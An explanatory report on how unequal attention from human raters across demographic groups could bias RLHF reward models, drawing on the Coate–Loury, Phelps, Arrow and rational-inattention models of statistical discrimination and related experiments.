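# Can unequal rater attention bias AI reward models against demographic groups? The Coate–Loury model applied to preference ratings

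## How ratings become a reward, and what statistical discrimination is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains AI language models on people's judgements of their answers. A rater, who may be a paid worker or a user of the product, sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one. From many such marks, a developer builds a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then trains the language model to produce answers of that kind. A mark depends on how carefully the rater read the answers as well as on their quality. If that care differs between demographic groups, the finished model may serve some groups worse than others. Since the early 1970s, economists have worked on a related problem in the labour market, where employers judge applicants on imperfect information. Their theories of statistical discrimination explain how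 unequal treatment can arise, and sometimes last, even when employers have no dislike of any group.

### From preference pairs to a reward

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) outline the three stages of training in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. First, the developer fine-tunes a model already trained on a large body of text, using selected prompts and responses. Raters then compare outputs for the same prompt, and the developer uses their comparisons to train a reward model, which gives every answer a single number. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model, now called the policy, to produce answers with higher numbers, with a penalty if it moves far from the model it started as.

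A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label for the answer that the rater chose. Data sets rarely include much else. Timestamps are often available, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, and rater identifiers sometimes are, but records of workload, breaks and earlier tasks are usually missing. The engineer who fits the reward model therefore usually cannot tell whether a rater read the answers for five minutes or only glanced at them.

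To turn labels into numbers, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952 that statisticians also apply to sports rankings. It gives the chance that a rater chooses answer A over answer B when the two have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, called the reward gap, so rewards of 5 and 3 give the same prediction as rewards of 1 and −1. With a gap of 0, raters are equally likely to choose either answer. They choose the higher-reward answer 73% of the time with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and about 98% with a gap of 4. Fitting uses the formula in reverse, estimating the gap from the raters' choices. If raters choose A over B in 88 cases out of 100, the gap that best explains their choices is the natural logarithm of 0.88/0.12, which is about 2.

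In practice nobody collects a hundred labels for each pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot arena, where 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times and each took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average. A typical answer in a reward data set takes part in one, so the reward model has to generalise from other answers. It is a neural network that computes a reward from features of the prompt and the answer, and training adjusts it until its predicted probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. Each label adds a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. When two answers' rewards differ by 2, the loss is 0.13 if the rater picks the answer with the higher reward and 2.13 if the rater picks the other one, so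 labels that the model gave a low probability change the network more. Because answers with similar features share what the network learns, raters' habits with one kind of text also affect the rewards of similar texts, including those no rater saw.

The formula also rests on assumptions about raters, which Sun and colleagues spell out. Every answer has a fixed true value. A rater perceives that value plus some personal error, and picks whichever answer then looks better. The difference between the two errors follows the same bell-like curve (a standard logistic distribution) for every prompt and every pair of answers. This last assumption matters most here, because it implies that raters are equally accurate whatever they read. In this report, attention means the probability that a rater reads both answers carefully before choosing. Otherwise the rater is skimming, and chooses at random or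 by a surface cue such as length or dialect. The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for attention, so if raters skim some material more than other material, the fitting procedure will attribute the difference to the answers.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain when a larger data set reduces the effect of rating errors. Errors that are independent of each other and centred on a stable preference matter less as labels accumulate. A persistent shift in one direction remains however many labels the developer collects, even if each rater errs independently of the others. They are writing about the effect of stress on raters, and they offer a hypothesis and a study plan but no measurements. The statistical point still applies to any lasting influence on labels.

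The final stage turns the reward into behaviour. The developer looks for the policy with the highest value of

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{divergence from the starting model}$$

where the divergence (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL) measures how far the policy's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation. Gao and colleagues, whose work Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recount, found that a policy which optimises too hard against an imperfect learned reward can get worse by the standard that the reward was meant to capture.

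The best policy under this trade-off multiplies the starting model's odds between any two answers by exactly $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where the gap is the difference in their rewards. Suppose a prompt has just two possible answers, the starting model gives each half the time, and $\beta$ is 1. A reward gap of 2 multiplies the odds by 7.4, so the trained policy gives the better answer 88% of the time. If the fitted gap is only 1, the policy gives it 73% of the time.

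So the size of the gap matters, as well as its sign. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only rank answers correctly, which is true when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, but not when the policy is trained under a penalty on divergence. In that case, a reward model that orders every pair correctly, but with gaps that are too small on one group's prompts, will improve the policy less on those prompts than elsewhere.

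### Discrimination from taste and discrimination from information

Before the 1950s, economists wrote little about discrimination. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) recalled that he began treating it as a matter of preferences when he was a graduate student. An employee may refuse to work under a woman or a black manager even for good pay, and a customer may avoid a black car salesman. Becker used "discrimination coefficients" to describe the strength of these preferences. He argued that whether competition drives prejudiced employers out of business depends on how preferences vary among employers and on how firms produce. He thought prejudice among employees and customers mattered more in practice, and he saw no reason to expect competition to remove it unless minorities could work and trade in enough efficient firms of their own.

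Statistical discrimination does not require such a taste. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, define it as using a person's observable characteristics as a proxy for relevant characteristics that the decision-maker cannot observe. Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, compared the employer to a traveller in a strange town who never dines at the hotel. The hotel will sometimes be better than the other restaurants, but the rule is rational if finding out about them costs enough and the hotel is worse at least half the time. An employer who thinks one group is less qualified on average, and who finds it expensive to assess individuals, uses skin color or sex in the same way. Phelps was not excusing such discrimination, which he called "no less damaging to its victims for being statistical."

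The formal model in that paper concerns a test. An applicant's score equals true skill plus random error, and the employer's best guess of the skill is a weighted average of the score and the mean of the applicant's group. The weight on the score is

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{variance of skill}}{\text{variance of skill} + \text{variance of error}}$$

and the group mean takes the remaining weight, $1-\gamma$. A noisier test pushes the guess towards the mean. Take two groups with the same average skill of 50 and the same variance of 100, and let the error variance of the test be 25 for one group and 100 for the other. The weights on the score are then 0.8 and 0.5. Of two applicants who both score 70, the employer rates the one from the well-measured group at 66 and the other at 60. At a score of 30 the order reverses, with guesses of 34 and 40. Poor measurement hurts the strong members of a group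 and shelters the weak ones.

Later economists gave this noisy-test version more attention than Phelps did. He spent only a few lines on it at the end of the paper, as "a further case". For most of the argument he assumed that black applicants had a lower average ability and a wider spread, and the wider spread makes a score more informative about them. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, found that assumption unappealing and pointed to evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for black students than for white ones. They also showed that a noisier test alone leaves the two groups with the same average pay, because gains at low scores offset losses at high scores. Average pay differs only with a further assumption, such as that employers dislike risk or hire only from the top of the range. In their extreme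 example, the test is perfect for white applicants and worthless for black ones, and employers want only people of above-average ability. Employers then hire half of the white applicants and none of the black ones, though ability is identical in the two groups. Aigner and Cain doubted that dislike of risk could account for pay differences of 10 to 30 percent, partly because a penalty that large ought to create a market for better tests.

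In Phelps's theory the groups differ from the outset, in their average or in how well the test measures them. Arrow (1971), in *The Theory of Discrimination*, needed no initial difference at all. Fang and Moro restate his model. A firm places workers in a skilled job and must pay a cost $c$ to find out whether a given worker has the skill. Skilled workers produce $v$ and receive a wage $w$, while unskilled ones receive nothing. If a share $s$ of a group has the skill, competition drives profit to zero where $c = s(v - w)$, so that

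$$w = v - \frac{c}{s}$$

When firms expect a smaller share of a group's workers to be skilled, they pay for more checks to find each skilled worker and offer a lower wage. Workers acquire the skill only if the wage gain exceeds their own training costs.

For example, suppose $v$ is 100, $c$ is 10 and the wage in unskilled work is 30. In both groups, a fifth of the workers can train at a cost below 10, another three tenths at a cost between 30 and 40, and the rest only at a cost above 60. If firms expect half of a group to be skilled, they offer 80. Training then raises a worker's wage by 50, so half of the group trains, as the firms expected. If firms expect only a fifth to be skilled, they offer 50. Training then raises a worker's wage by 20, so a fifth of the group trains, again as the firms expected. Two groups with identical abilities and costs can remain at these two different outcomes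 indefinitely. The firms' beliefs are self-confirming because they lead people to act in ways that produce the evidence for them.

Both theories assume that employers' beliefs are accurate. Aigner and Cain insisted on this because an employer who misjudges a group loses money to rivals who judge it correctly. Some later work disagrees, and *Race Discrimination*, a 2020 review in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, covers recent research on statistical discrimination based on inaccurate beliefs. This argument from competition looks weaker for ratings than for hiring, because a rater who wrongly expects poor answers in some dialect, and so does not read them, will seldom lose anything by the mistake.

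### Whose attention, and whose text

A preference pair can involve a demographic group in two ways. The rater group is the rater's own demographic group, and the text group is the one that a prompt or answer signals through dialect, language, a name or a subject. Unequal attention causes different harm in each case.

Suppose that older users of a chat assistant like short answers, while younger users like detailed ones but skim more. The younger users' clicks then carry less information about what they want, so the fitted reward favours short answers and everyone gets an assistant suited to older users' tastes. Attention here differs by rater group, and the bias is in whose preferences the reward reflects. Now suppose that all raters skim more when a prompt is in African American English. If they choose at random, the fitted reward gaps between answers to those prompts are too small, and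 the policy improves less for people who write that way. If they instead choose by a surface cue and reject answers in the dialect, the reward model learns to give the dialect lower scores. Attention here differs by text group, and recruiting more representative raters would not help if they skimmed the same prompts.

Researchers have shown that raters' backgrounds shape labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Sap and colleagues, who found that annotators' identities and beliefs influence what they label as toxic, and Santy and colleagues, who found that language data sets and models align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. As summarised there, both findings concern differences in judgement, which can arise even when people read with equal care. A rater who reads a dialect answer closely and marks it down out of dislike is showing what Becker called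 a taste for discrimination, whereas statistical discrimination describes a rater who doesn't read the answer because they expect it to be poor.

The question is whether attention that differs by rater group or text group can bias the reward a model learns, and whether that bias can sustain itself as the low wage does in Arrow's model. To sustain itself, the bias must affect something that responds as Arrow's workers respond to the wage. The policy could play this role, since weak rewards on one group's prompts mean weak training there, and answers that stay mediocre give raters little reason to start reading them. Whether the economics carries over depends partly on what determines attention, which differs across the economic models. In Phelps's model and in the 1993 model by Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury, the standard formal account of self-confirming stereotypes, employers receive a score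 whose accuracy they cannot change. Arrow's employers pay a set price to learn the truth. In later models, employers and landlords choose how much to read about each applicant, so a low opinion of a group can itself be the reason for not looking.

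## The Coate–Loury model of job standards and workers' investment

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, asked whether the jobs that minorities gain through affirmative action would last if the policy ended. They thought this depended on how the policy affects employers' beliefs, so they built a model in which employers form their beliefs from experience. As in Arrow's theory, workers decide whether to acquire a skill. But Arrow's employers pay the two groups different wages for the same work, which is illegal and fairly easy to detect. In Coate and Loury's model, everyone in a job earns the same wage, and employers discriminate when deciding who gets the better job.

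### Standards and investment

Every worker belongs to one of two groups, B or W, and employers can see which. Anyone can do the basic job, but only a qualified worker does the demanding one well. Workers first decide whether to become qualified, at a cost $c$ that represents effort such as studying hard at school or learning good work habits. The cost varies between workers, and the share of workers whose cost is $c$ or less, $G(c)$, is the same in both groups.

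Chance then matches workers with employers. An employer cannot see whether a worker has qualified, only the worker's group and a score $\theta$ between 0 and 1, which tends to be higher for qualified workers. A worker who gets the demanding job gains $\omega$, qualified or not. The employer gains $x_q$ if that worker is qualified and loses $x_u$ otherwise. The basic job is worth zero to both sides. (The symbols are Coate and Loury's, so $r$, $s$ and $\beta$ below have new meanings.)

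An employer who believes that a share $\pi$ of a group is qualified combines that belief with the score by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{qualified} \mid \theta) = \frac{\pi f_q(\theta)}{\pi f_q(\theta) + (1-\pi) f_u(\theta)}$$

Here $f_q$ and $f_u$ are the probability densities of the score for qualified and unqualified workers. Offering the demanding job pays if the expected gain at least covers the expected loss, which works out as

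$$r \ge \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{f_u(\theta)}{f_q(\theta)}, \qquad r = \frac{x_q}{x_u}$$

The ratio $f_u/f_q$ falls as the score rises, so the rule amounts to a minimum score, the standard $s^*(\pi)$. The better an employer's opinion of a group, the lower the standard it sets for that group.

Workers care about how much qualifying improves their chances. Let $F_q(s)$ and $F_u(s)$ be the probabilities that a qualified and an unqualified worker score below the standard $s$. The expected benefit of qualifying is then

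$$\beta(s) = \omega\,[F_u(s) - F_q(s)]$$

and everyone whose cost is no higher than this invests. The benefit is zero when the standard is 0, because everyone gets the job, and zero again when it is 1, because nobody does. It peaks somewhere in between, so an employer can discourage effort by being too lenient as well as by being too strict.

A belief confirms itself if it leads to a standard at which exactly the expected share of the group qualifies:

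$$\pi = G(\beta(s^*(\pi)))$$

### Several self-confirming beliefs

The condition applies to each group separately. If it has only one solution, employers must hold the same belief about both groups. If it has several, employers can believe that W workers are more likely to be qualified than B workers and be right about both groups. Coate and Loury call this a discriminatory equilibrium.

For example, suppose that the score has density $2\theta$ for qualified workers and $2(1-\theta)$ for unqualified ones, and that an employer's gain and loss are equal. The standard is then $1-\pi$. Let $\omega$ be 100. In both groups, a tenth of the workers can qualify at a cost of 10, another four tenths at costs spread evenly between 40 and 45, and the rest only at a cost above 60. Two beliefs that confirm themselves are 50% and 10%:

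| Employers' belief | Minimum score | Qualified workers who get the job | Unqualified workers who get the job | Benefit of qualifying | Share who qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 50 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 19% | 1% | 18 | 10% |

If employers hold the first belief about W workers and the second about B workers, they hire a W worker who scores 0.7 but not a B worker with the same score. They are reading the score correctly, because a W worker with that score is 70% likely to be qualified and a B worker only 21%.

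Each standard $s$ is optimal for an employer at only one belief about what share of a group is qualified. Coate and Loury show that if, at some standard, more workers would qualify than the matching belief assumes, and scores and costs vary smoothly, the equation has at least two solutions above zero. This happens whenever $\omega$ or $r$ is large enough. If qualifying costs everyone something, the belief that nobody in a group is qualified is also self-confirming, because employers who hold it offer nobody the job, so nobody invests.

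Not every self-confirming belief would last. Coate and Loury suppose that employers revise their belief each period to match the share of workers who qualified in the last one, and they call a self-confirming belief stable if beliefs that start near it return to it. In the example, a belief of about 31% also confirms itself, but it is unstable. If employers start with a belief of 32%, then 38% of the group qualifies, and 50% does in the next period. If they start at 30%, the share drops to 26% and then to 10%. In general, a self-confirming belief is stable if a small change in it changes the share who qualify by a smaller amount. Small errors in employers' perception would soon move them away from an unstable belief, so such a belief is unlikely to explain long-lasting discrimination.

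B workers would be better off if employers held the higher belief about them. Employers would also benefit, because more workers would be qualified, and W workers would not be affected. Fang and Moro describe the low-belief outcome as a coordination failure between B workers and firms, in a model where the outcomes of B and W workers don't affect each other. They also note that theories of this kind are better at explaining why inequality persists than how it began, since nothing in the model determines which group employers will hold the low belief about.

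### A test with three results

Coate and Loury also work through a case where the test has only three results. Qualified workers either pass or get an unclear result, unqualified workers either fail or get an unclear result, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let the chance of an unclear result be 0.3 for qualified workers ($p_q$) and 0.2 for unqualified ones ($p_u$), as Coate and Loury suggest. For illustration, let $r$ be 1/3, so that a bad placement costs an employer three times what a good one earns, and let $\omega$ be 0.9.

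Employers give the demanding job to everyone who passes and to nobody who fails. Their beliefs matter only when the result is unclear. They then give a worker the benefit of the doubt if the share of qualified workers in the group is at least

$$\hat\pi = \frac{p_u/p_q}{r + p_u/p_q} = \frac{2/3}{1/3 + 2/3} \approx 66.7\%$$

If employers are strict and reject unclear results, a qualified worker gets the job with probability 0.7 and an unqualified worker never does. The benefit of qualifying is $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$, so 63% of the group qualifies. That is below the 66.7% cut-off, so employers are right to be strict. If employers are lenient and accept unclear results, a qualified worker always gets the job and an unqualified worker gets it with probability 0.2. The benefit is then $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, so 72% qualify and employers are right to be lenient. Both beliefs are stable because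 a small error in either would not move it across the cut-off.

When employers are lenient towards W workers and strict towards B workers, a gap of 9 percentage points in the share who are qualified becomes a gap of 33.5 points in the share who get the demanding job. Employers place 77.6% of W workers in that job (all the qualified ones and a fifth of the others) but only 44.1% of B workers.

### A free and fixed signal

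In the Coate–Loury model, every employer sees the result of a test that is free and equally accurate for both groups, and no employer can improve the test or skip it. An employer who is stricter with B workers sees their unclear results just as well as those of W workers, but makes a different decision about them. A higher standard makes it less worthwhile for workers to put in the effort to qualify, so fewer do, and that justifies the standard.

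The model therefore cannot show that unequal attention sustains itself. Applied to raters, it would describe people who read every answer carefully but hold answers in one dialect to a higher standard. Only later models, in which people choose how much attention to give, include a reason for raters to read one group's material less closely.

An employer that understood all this still could not change it alone. Workers decide whether to invest before they know which employer they will meet, so if one employer relaxed its standard, it would lose money on the extra placements without changing workers' incentives. Employers would have to act together, or the government would have to intervene.

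In a footnote, Coate and Loury consider a single employer who thinks that the minority workers in its own workforce have less innate ability. The belief may seem confirmed, because workers with little hope of promotion put less effort into their early years at the firm. But an employer who fully understood the situation "would experiment with different promotion standards" to find out whether the belief was true. A developer collecting ratings for its own model looks more like this employer than like one of many employers. It can pay for careful reading of one group's prompts, train on the results and see whether the answers improve.

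### Requiring equal assignment rates

A government could end the stereotype by making employers use the same standard for both groups, which would give both groups the same reason to invest. But to enforce this, the government would have to see everything the employer saw. Coate and Loury therefore study a rule about outcomes, which requires each employer to place the same share of each group in the demanding job.

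In the three-result example, accepting B workers with unclear results raises their placement rate from 44.1% to 70.4%, still below the 77.6% for W workers. To close the remaining gap, employers can either place some B workers who failed the test or turn away some W workers with unclear results. A worker who failed is certainly unqualified, so placing one costs the full $x_u$. A W worker with an unclear result is 79% likely to be qualified, and turning one away forgoes an expected profit of only $x_u/17$. Closing the gap by one percentage point requires placing an extra 1% of B workers or turning away 1% of W workers. Placing failing B workers is therefore cheaper if W workers outnumber B workers by more than 17 to 1, that is, if they make up more than about 94% of the workforce.

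In that case, employers leave W workers' treatment unchanged and place a fraction $\alpha$ of the B workers who fail, where

$$\alpha = \frac{0.72 - \pi_b}{1 - \pi_b}$$

and $\pi_b$ is the share of B workers who are qualified. With $\pi_b$ at 63%, $\alpha$ is 24%. A B worker who does not invest now has a better chance of the job, so the benefit of investing falls to $(1-\alpha) \times 0.72$, and only 54% of the group qualifies. To meet the rule, employers must then place 38% of those who fail, which lowers the share who qualify to 44%. The process settles when 28% of B workers are qualified and employers place 61% of those who fail.

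Coate and Loury call this the patronizing equilibrium. The two groups hold the demanding job at the same rate, but 93% of the W workers in it are qualified, compared with only 36% of the B workers. Employers correctly believe that fewer B workers are qualified than before the rule. An outcome with 72% of both groups qualified would also satisfy the rule, but it is unstable. If employers' belief about B workers slips slightly below 72%, they start giving the demanding job to a few who fail, which starts the decline.

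Coate and Loury prove that patronizing equilibria also exist with smoothly varying scores, for a range of payoffs and group sizes. However, the rule is guaranteed to remove the stereotype if raising the standard always lowers the share of a group that employers place, even after workers adjust their effort. Roughly, this holds if the test reveals little about who invested, or if qualifying is a poor investment for the average worker even under the best incentives. Fang and Moro regard the fixed wage as a weakness, because a quota changes how profitable each group's workers are to employ and wages would normally respond.

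Paying workers directly avoids the problem in most cases. If B workers in the three-result example receive a bonus of 0.06 for getting the demanding job, 67.2% of them qualify even under strict treatment, which is just enough to make employers lenient. Employers remain lenient when the bonus ends, because 72% of B workers qualify under lenient treatment without it. A subsidy to employers can backfire as the quota does, by lowering the standard so far that qualifying hardly improves a worker's chance of getting the job. A quota in rating data would carry the same risk only if it reduced how much a better answer raises the reward.

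### Laboratory tests

*Experimenting with Affirmative Action* (Kidd, Carlin and Pot, 2008) tested the effect of a quota in the laboratory, with participants playing the workers and a computer playing the employers. Behaviour matched most of the theory's predictions when the payoffs should have produced a "benign" equilibrium, in which the stereotype disappears, but not when they should have produced the patronizing equilibrium. An earlier working paper, *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007), reported that participants invested too much, which it attributed to a certainty effect, the tendency to give extra weight to a sure outcome. Under a quota of this kind, a worker who invests is sure to get the better job.

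The 2008 experiment did not include a case in which the quota should make the stereotype worse, as in the example above. Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013), in *Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota*, added one. They recruited 90 students in Melbourne, and again a computer played the employers. In each round a participant drew a cost between 0 and 100 points and decided whether to invest, when the better job was worth 100 points more than the other. The table gives the percentage of decisions to invest, with the prediction first and then the figure for the last three rounds of each phase:

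| Predicted effect of the quota | Before the quota | During the quota | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype disappears | 10 / 43 | 40 / 43 | 40 / 47 |
| Stereotype weakens but remains | 10 / 31 | 20 / 27 | 10 / 28 |
| Stereotype worsens | 40 / 63 | 20 / 38 | 40 / 50 |

Participants invested more than predicted in every phase. In the third case, investment fell during the quota and recovered afterwards, as the theory predicts. But participants also tended to invest less over the rounds. Once Feltovich and colleagues allowed for that trend, introducing the quota had no significant effect in this case, though removing it still raised investment. The evidence for a harmful quota is therefore weak. The quota also always came second, so its effect is hard to separate from that of experience.

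Experiments with computerised employers cannot show whether people would form self-confirming beliefs. *Discrimination in the Labor Market* (de Haan, Offerman and Sloof, 2011) used human employers. It found no systematic discrimination when each employer considered one applicant at a time, as in Coate and Loury's model, but did find it when a worker from each group competed for the same job. With competition, a slight difference in the groups' past investment can decide who is hired, which discourages the group that is behind from investing. A substantial minority of employers still refused to discriminate when doing so would have earned them more. A preference pair is also a contest between two candidates, so the version with competition may be the better guide to what happens when only one of the answers is in a dialect.

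Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, created discrimination by giving the groups different histories. Their game is closer to Arrow's theory, with no test score and with people playing both firms and workers. At first, "purple" workers had higher investment costs than "green" ones. After the costs became equal, purple workers still invested less and firms still hired fewer of them. A subsidy for hiring purple workers almost eliminated the difference, but the difference returned when the subsidy ended. A longer subsidy left some improvement. Throughout the experiment, firms reported how likely they thought workers were to have invested. The subsidy changed whom firms hired but had little effect on these beliefs.

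## Employers and landlords who choose how much to read

In Coate and Loury's model, employers see every worker's test result without effort. Most real employers receive more applications than they care to read and must choose which to open. In *Attention Discrimination*, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2016) recorded these choices in three field experiments. They sent applications from invented people to Czech landlords, Czech employers and German employers, and varied the applicant's name. Employers generally read less about applicants with minority names, while landlords read more about them.

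### Who opened the link

Between December 2009 and August 2010, the researchers answered 1,800 advertisements for small flats, mostly in Prague. Each email came from Jiří Hájek (a typical Czech name), Phan Quyet Nguyen (which most Czechs take to be Vietnamese) or Gejza Horváth (which most take to be Roma). Some emails only asked for a viewing, and some added a sentence about the applicant. Another 762 linked to the applicant's personal website, with a hidden code in the link that showed which landlords clicked. The site hid the applicant's education, job, age, marital status and smoking habits in separate boxes, and software recorded which ones each landlord opened.

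The Czech job applications, in 2012, went to 274 employers with openings in sales, customer service and office work, and linked to an online résumé. In Germany, in 2013, the researchers wrote to 745 employers under two German names and two Turkish ones. There the link led to a message about a server error, which let the researchers count how often an employer tried again and see who wrote back to ask for the résumé. Bartoš and colleagues report these shares:

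| | Majority name | Minority names |
|---|---|---|
| Czech landlords who opened the website | 33% | Asian 38%, Roma 44% |
| Czech employers who opened the résumé | 63% | Asian 47%, Roma 66% |
| German employers who clicked on the résumé link | 81% | Turkish 75% |
| German employers who wrote to ask for the résumé | 31% | Turkish 19% |

Landlords looked up an average of 1.75 of the five facts about minority applicants and 1.29 about the majority applicant. The gap was largest for the applicant's job, which matters for paying the rent, so curiosity about unfamiliar people probably doesn't explain the gap.

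In Germany, the gap grew with the effort required. It was 6 percentage points when employers only had to click, which could be due to chance, and 12 points when they had to write an email. Applicants who mentioned having looked for work for a year and a half, a bad sign unrelated to ethnicity, saw a similar effect. The share of employers who clicked fell from 83% to 73%, and the share who asked for the résumé fell from 27% to 18%.

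The Czech employers fit the pattern less well. They were as likely to open the Roma applicant's résumé as the majority applicant's, though they invited the Roma applicant to interviews less often (8% against 14%, a difference that could be chance in a sample this small). Social class does not explain why employers read the Asian applicant's résumé least, because survey respondents associated the Roma name with the lowest status.

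### When reading can change the decision

Bartoš and colleagues attribute the difference between employers and landlords to what each stands to gain from reading an application. Reading takes time, so it is worthwhile only if it might change the decision. Suppose that accepting a suitable applicant earns 100, accepting an unsuitable one loses 100, and rejecting anyone earns nothing. Reading an application costs 15 and shows for certain whether the applicant is suitable. An employer believes that 30% of majority applicants and 10% of minority applicants are suitable, while a landlord believes that 90% and 70% are.

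| | Suitable | Decision without reading | Value of reading | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer, majority applicant | 30% | Reject | 30 | 30% |
| Employer, minority applicant | 10% | Reject | 10 | 0% |
| Landlord, majority applicant | 90% | Accept | 10 | 100% |
| Landlord, minority applicant | 70% | Accept | 30 | 70% |

If the employer read no applications, they would reject everyone, so reading helps only when it reveals a suitable applicant. That happens 30% of the time for the majority and 10% for the minority, so reading is worth 30 for a majority applicant and 10 for a minority applicant. The employer therefore reads only the majority's applications. The landlord would accept everyone without reading, so reading helps only when it reveals an unsuitable tenant. That is more likely for a minority applicant, so the landlord reads only about the minority. When people have a low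 opinion of a group, they pay less attention to its members if they accept few applicants and more if they accept most.

Unequal reading hurts the minority in both markets. The groups differ by 20 points in suitability, but by 30 points in how often they succeed. This employer also never learns which minority applicants are suitable, so being suitable gains them nothing there. Bartoš and colleagues suggest that this could explain why, in a 2004 US experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, a better résumé raised the chance of a callback more for applicants with white-sounding names than for those with African-American-sounding names.

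In the general model, the reader combines a noisy signal with the group average, just as Phelps's employer does, but chooses how accurate the signal will be and pays more for greater accuracy. If quality in a group follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then learning an applicant's exact quality is worth

$$\sigma\,[\varphi(d) - d\,(1-\Phi(d))]$$

where $d$ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the group's average and the lowest quality that the reader would accept, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and distribution functions. The value is $0.40\sigma$ when the average lies exactly at the threshold, $0.20\sigma$ at half a standard deviation away and $0.08\sigma$ at one. The direction makes no difference. Readers should therefore pay most attention to the group whose average is nearest to the threshold, whether above or below it.

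A rater looking for a rare excellent answer is like the employer, and would skim text from a group they expected little of, while a rater checking mostly acceptable answers for harmful ones is like the landlord, and would read that group's text more closely. So whether raters skim a dialect they have a low opinion of depends on the task.

### How well the explanation fits

A simpler explanation is that people find applications from an unfamiliar group harder to interpret and so learn less from reading them. The proofs that Bartoš and colleagues published with the paper show that attention falls in both kinds of market when reading takes more effort, but landlords read more about minority applicants. The researchers also surveyed about 90 landlords and 90 personnel managers. Both groups expected to be less satisfied with minority applicants, so landlords do not seem to have read more because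 they thought well of them. Landlords expected all applicants' websites to be equally informative. Managers rated minority résumés as somewhat less informative (2.6 against 3.0 on a four-point scale), though the difference could be due to chance. Difficulty of interpretation may therefore explain part of what employers did.

The comparison between markets is also weak because flats and jobs differ in much more than how many applicants succeed. The researchers could not test for a switch within one market, because no part of the Czech job market had an invitation rate near 50%. The theory doesn't require anyone to do the calculation. Bartoš and colleagues note that people may follow screening habits that have worked well enough before.

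The landlords do not quite match the landlord in the table either. When an email gave only a name, they invited the majority applicant to a viewing 78% of the time and the minority applicants 41% of the time. The typical landlord was therefore slightly inclined to turn minority applicants down. The theory implies that more reading then helps those applicants, which is roughly what happened. When the email included a link, invitations to minority applicants rose to 49%, while invitations to the majority applicant fell to 72%, though that fall could be due to chance. Adding a sentence saying that the applicant had a degree and a steady job raised minority applicants' invitations by 15 points and left the majority applicant's unchanged. The invented tenants all had backgrounds that looked reliable, so anyone who read about them would usually find something favourable.

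In an earlier version of their paper, from 2013, Bartoš and colleagues estimated how much of the discrimination came from unequal reading. They compared the penalty for a minority name before and after allowing for whether the reader had opened the link. Among Czech employers, the penalty for the Asian name fell from 8.1 to 6.6 points, about a fifth. Among landlords, the penalty for minority names rose from 23 to 26 points, because the extra reading had been helping those applicants. Neither change was statistically significant. Clicks are also a crude measure of reading, since in some firms an assistant prints every résumé for someone else to read. The experiments show clearly that a name affects whether people read, but they give only a rough idea of how much this affects who succeeds.

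A reader who learns the applicant's group only after reading cannot use it to decide how much to read. Bartoš and colleagues therefore expect a stereotyped group to do better if employers see names late in the process, even if still before the final decision. The experiments did not test this prediction. In Phelps's model the order makes no difference, because the employer gets the same test score either way.

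### One promotion and two candidates

In the model of Bartoš and colleagues, the groups differ in average quality from the outset, and nothing the reader does changes that. They speculate that applicants who expect nobody to read their résumés may put less work into their qualifications, but they don't model this. Echenique and Li (2022) include this effect in *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination*, where the two candidates start out identical.

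An employer will promote either Michael or Wendy, each of whom stands for a group. Each can work hard at a cost $C$, raising their chance of being productive from $l$ to $h$. The promotion is worth 1 to the person who gets it, and the employer gains 1 if that person is productive and nothing otherwise. The employer sees neither effort nor productivity, but can buy information at a price $\lambda$ per unit of uncertainty removed. The employer also chooses what to check, and might check carefully whether Wendy is better than Michael but hardly check whether he is better than her.

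In Echenique and Li's example, $h$ is 0.8, $l$ is 0.6 and $\lambda$ is 0.3. Suppose the employer expects Michael to work hard and Wendy not to. The most profitable way of using information then leads to these promotions:

| | How often this happens | Chance that Michael gets the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Michael is more productive | 32% | 98% |
| They are equally productive | 56% | 74% |
| Wendy is more productive | 12% | 9% |

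The employer mainly checks for the rare case in which Wendy is better and otherwise tends to promote Michael. This takes less information, and the promoted candidate is still productive 90% of the time, compared with 92% if information were free.

These odds give Wendy less reason to work hard. Michael is productive 80% of the time, and then the most she can do is match him, which raises her chance of promotion from 2% to 26%. Wendy is productive 60% of the time, and if Michael then matches her, his chance rises from 9% to 74%. Overall, hard work raises Wendy's chance of promotion by about 6.5 points and Michael's by about 9.8. If hard work is worthwhile only when it raises that chance by more than 7 points, Michael works hard and Wendy does not. The employer's unequal attention therefore produces the difference in effort that the employer expected, which in turn justifies the unequal attention.

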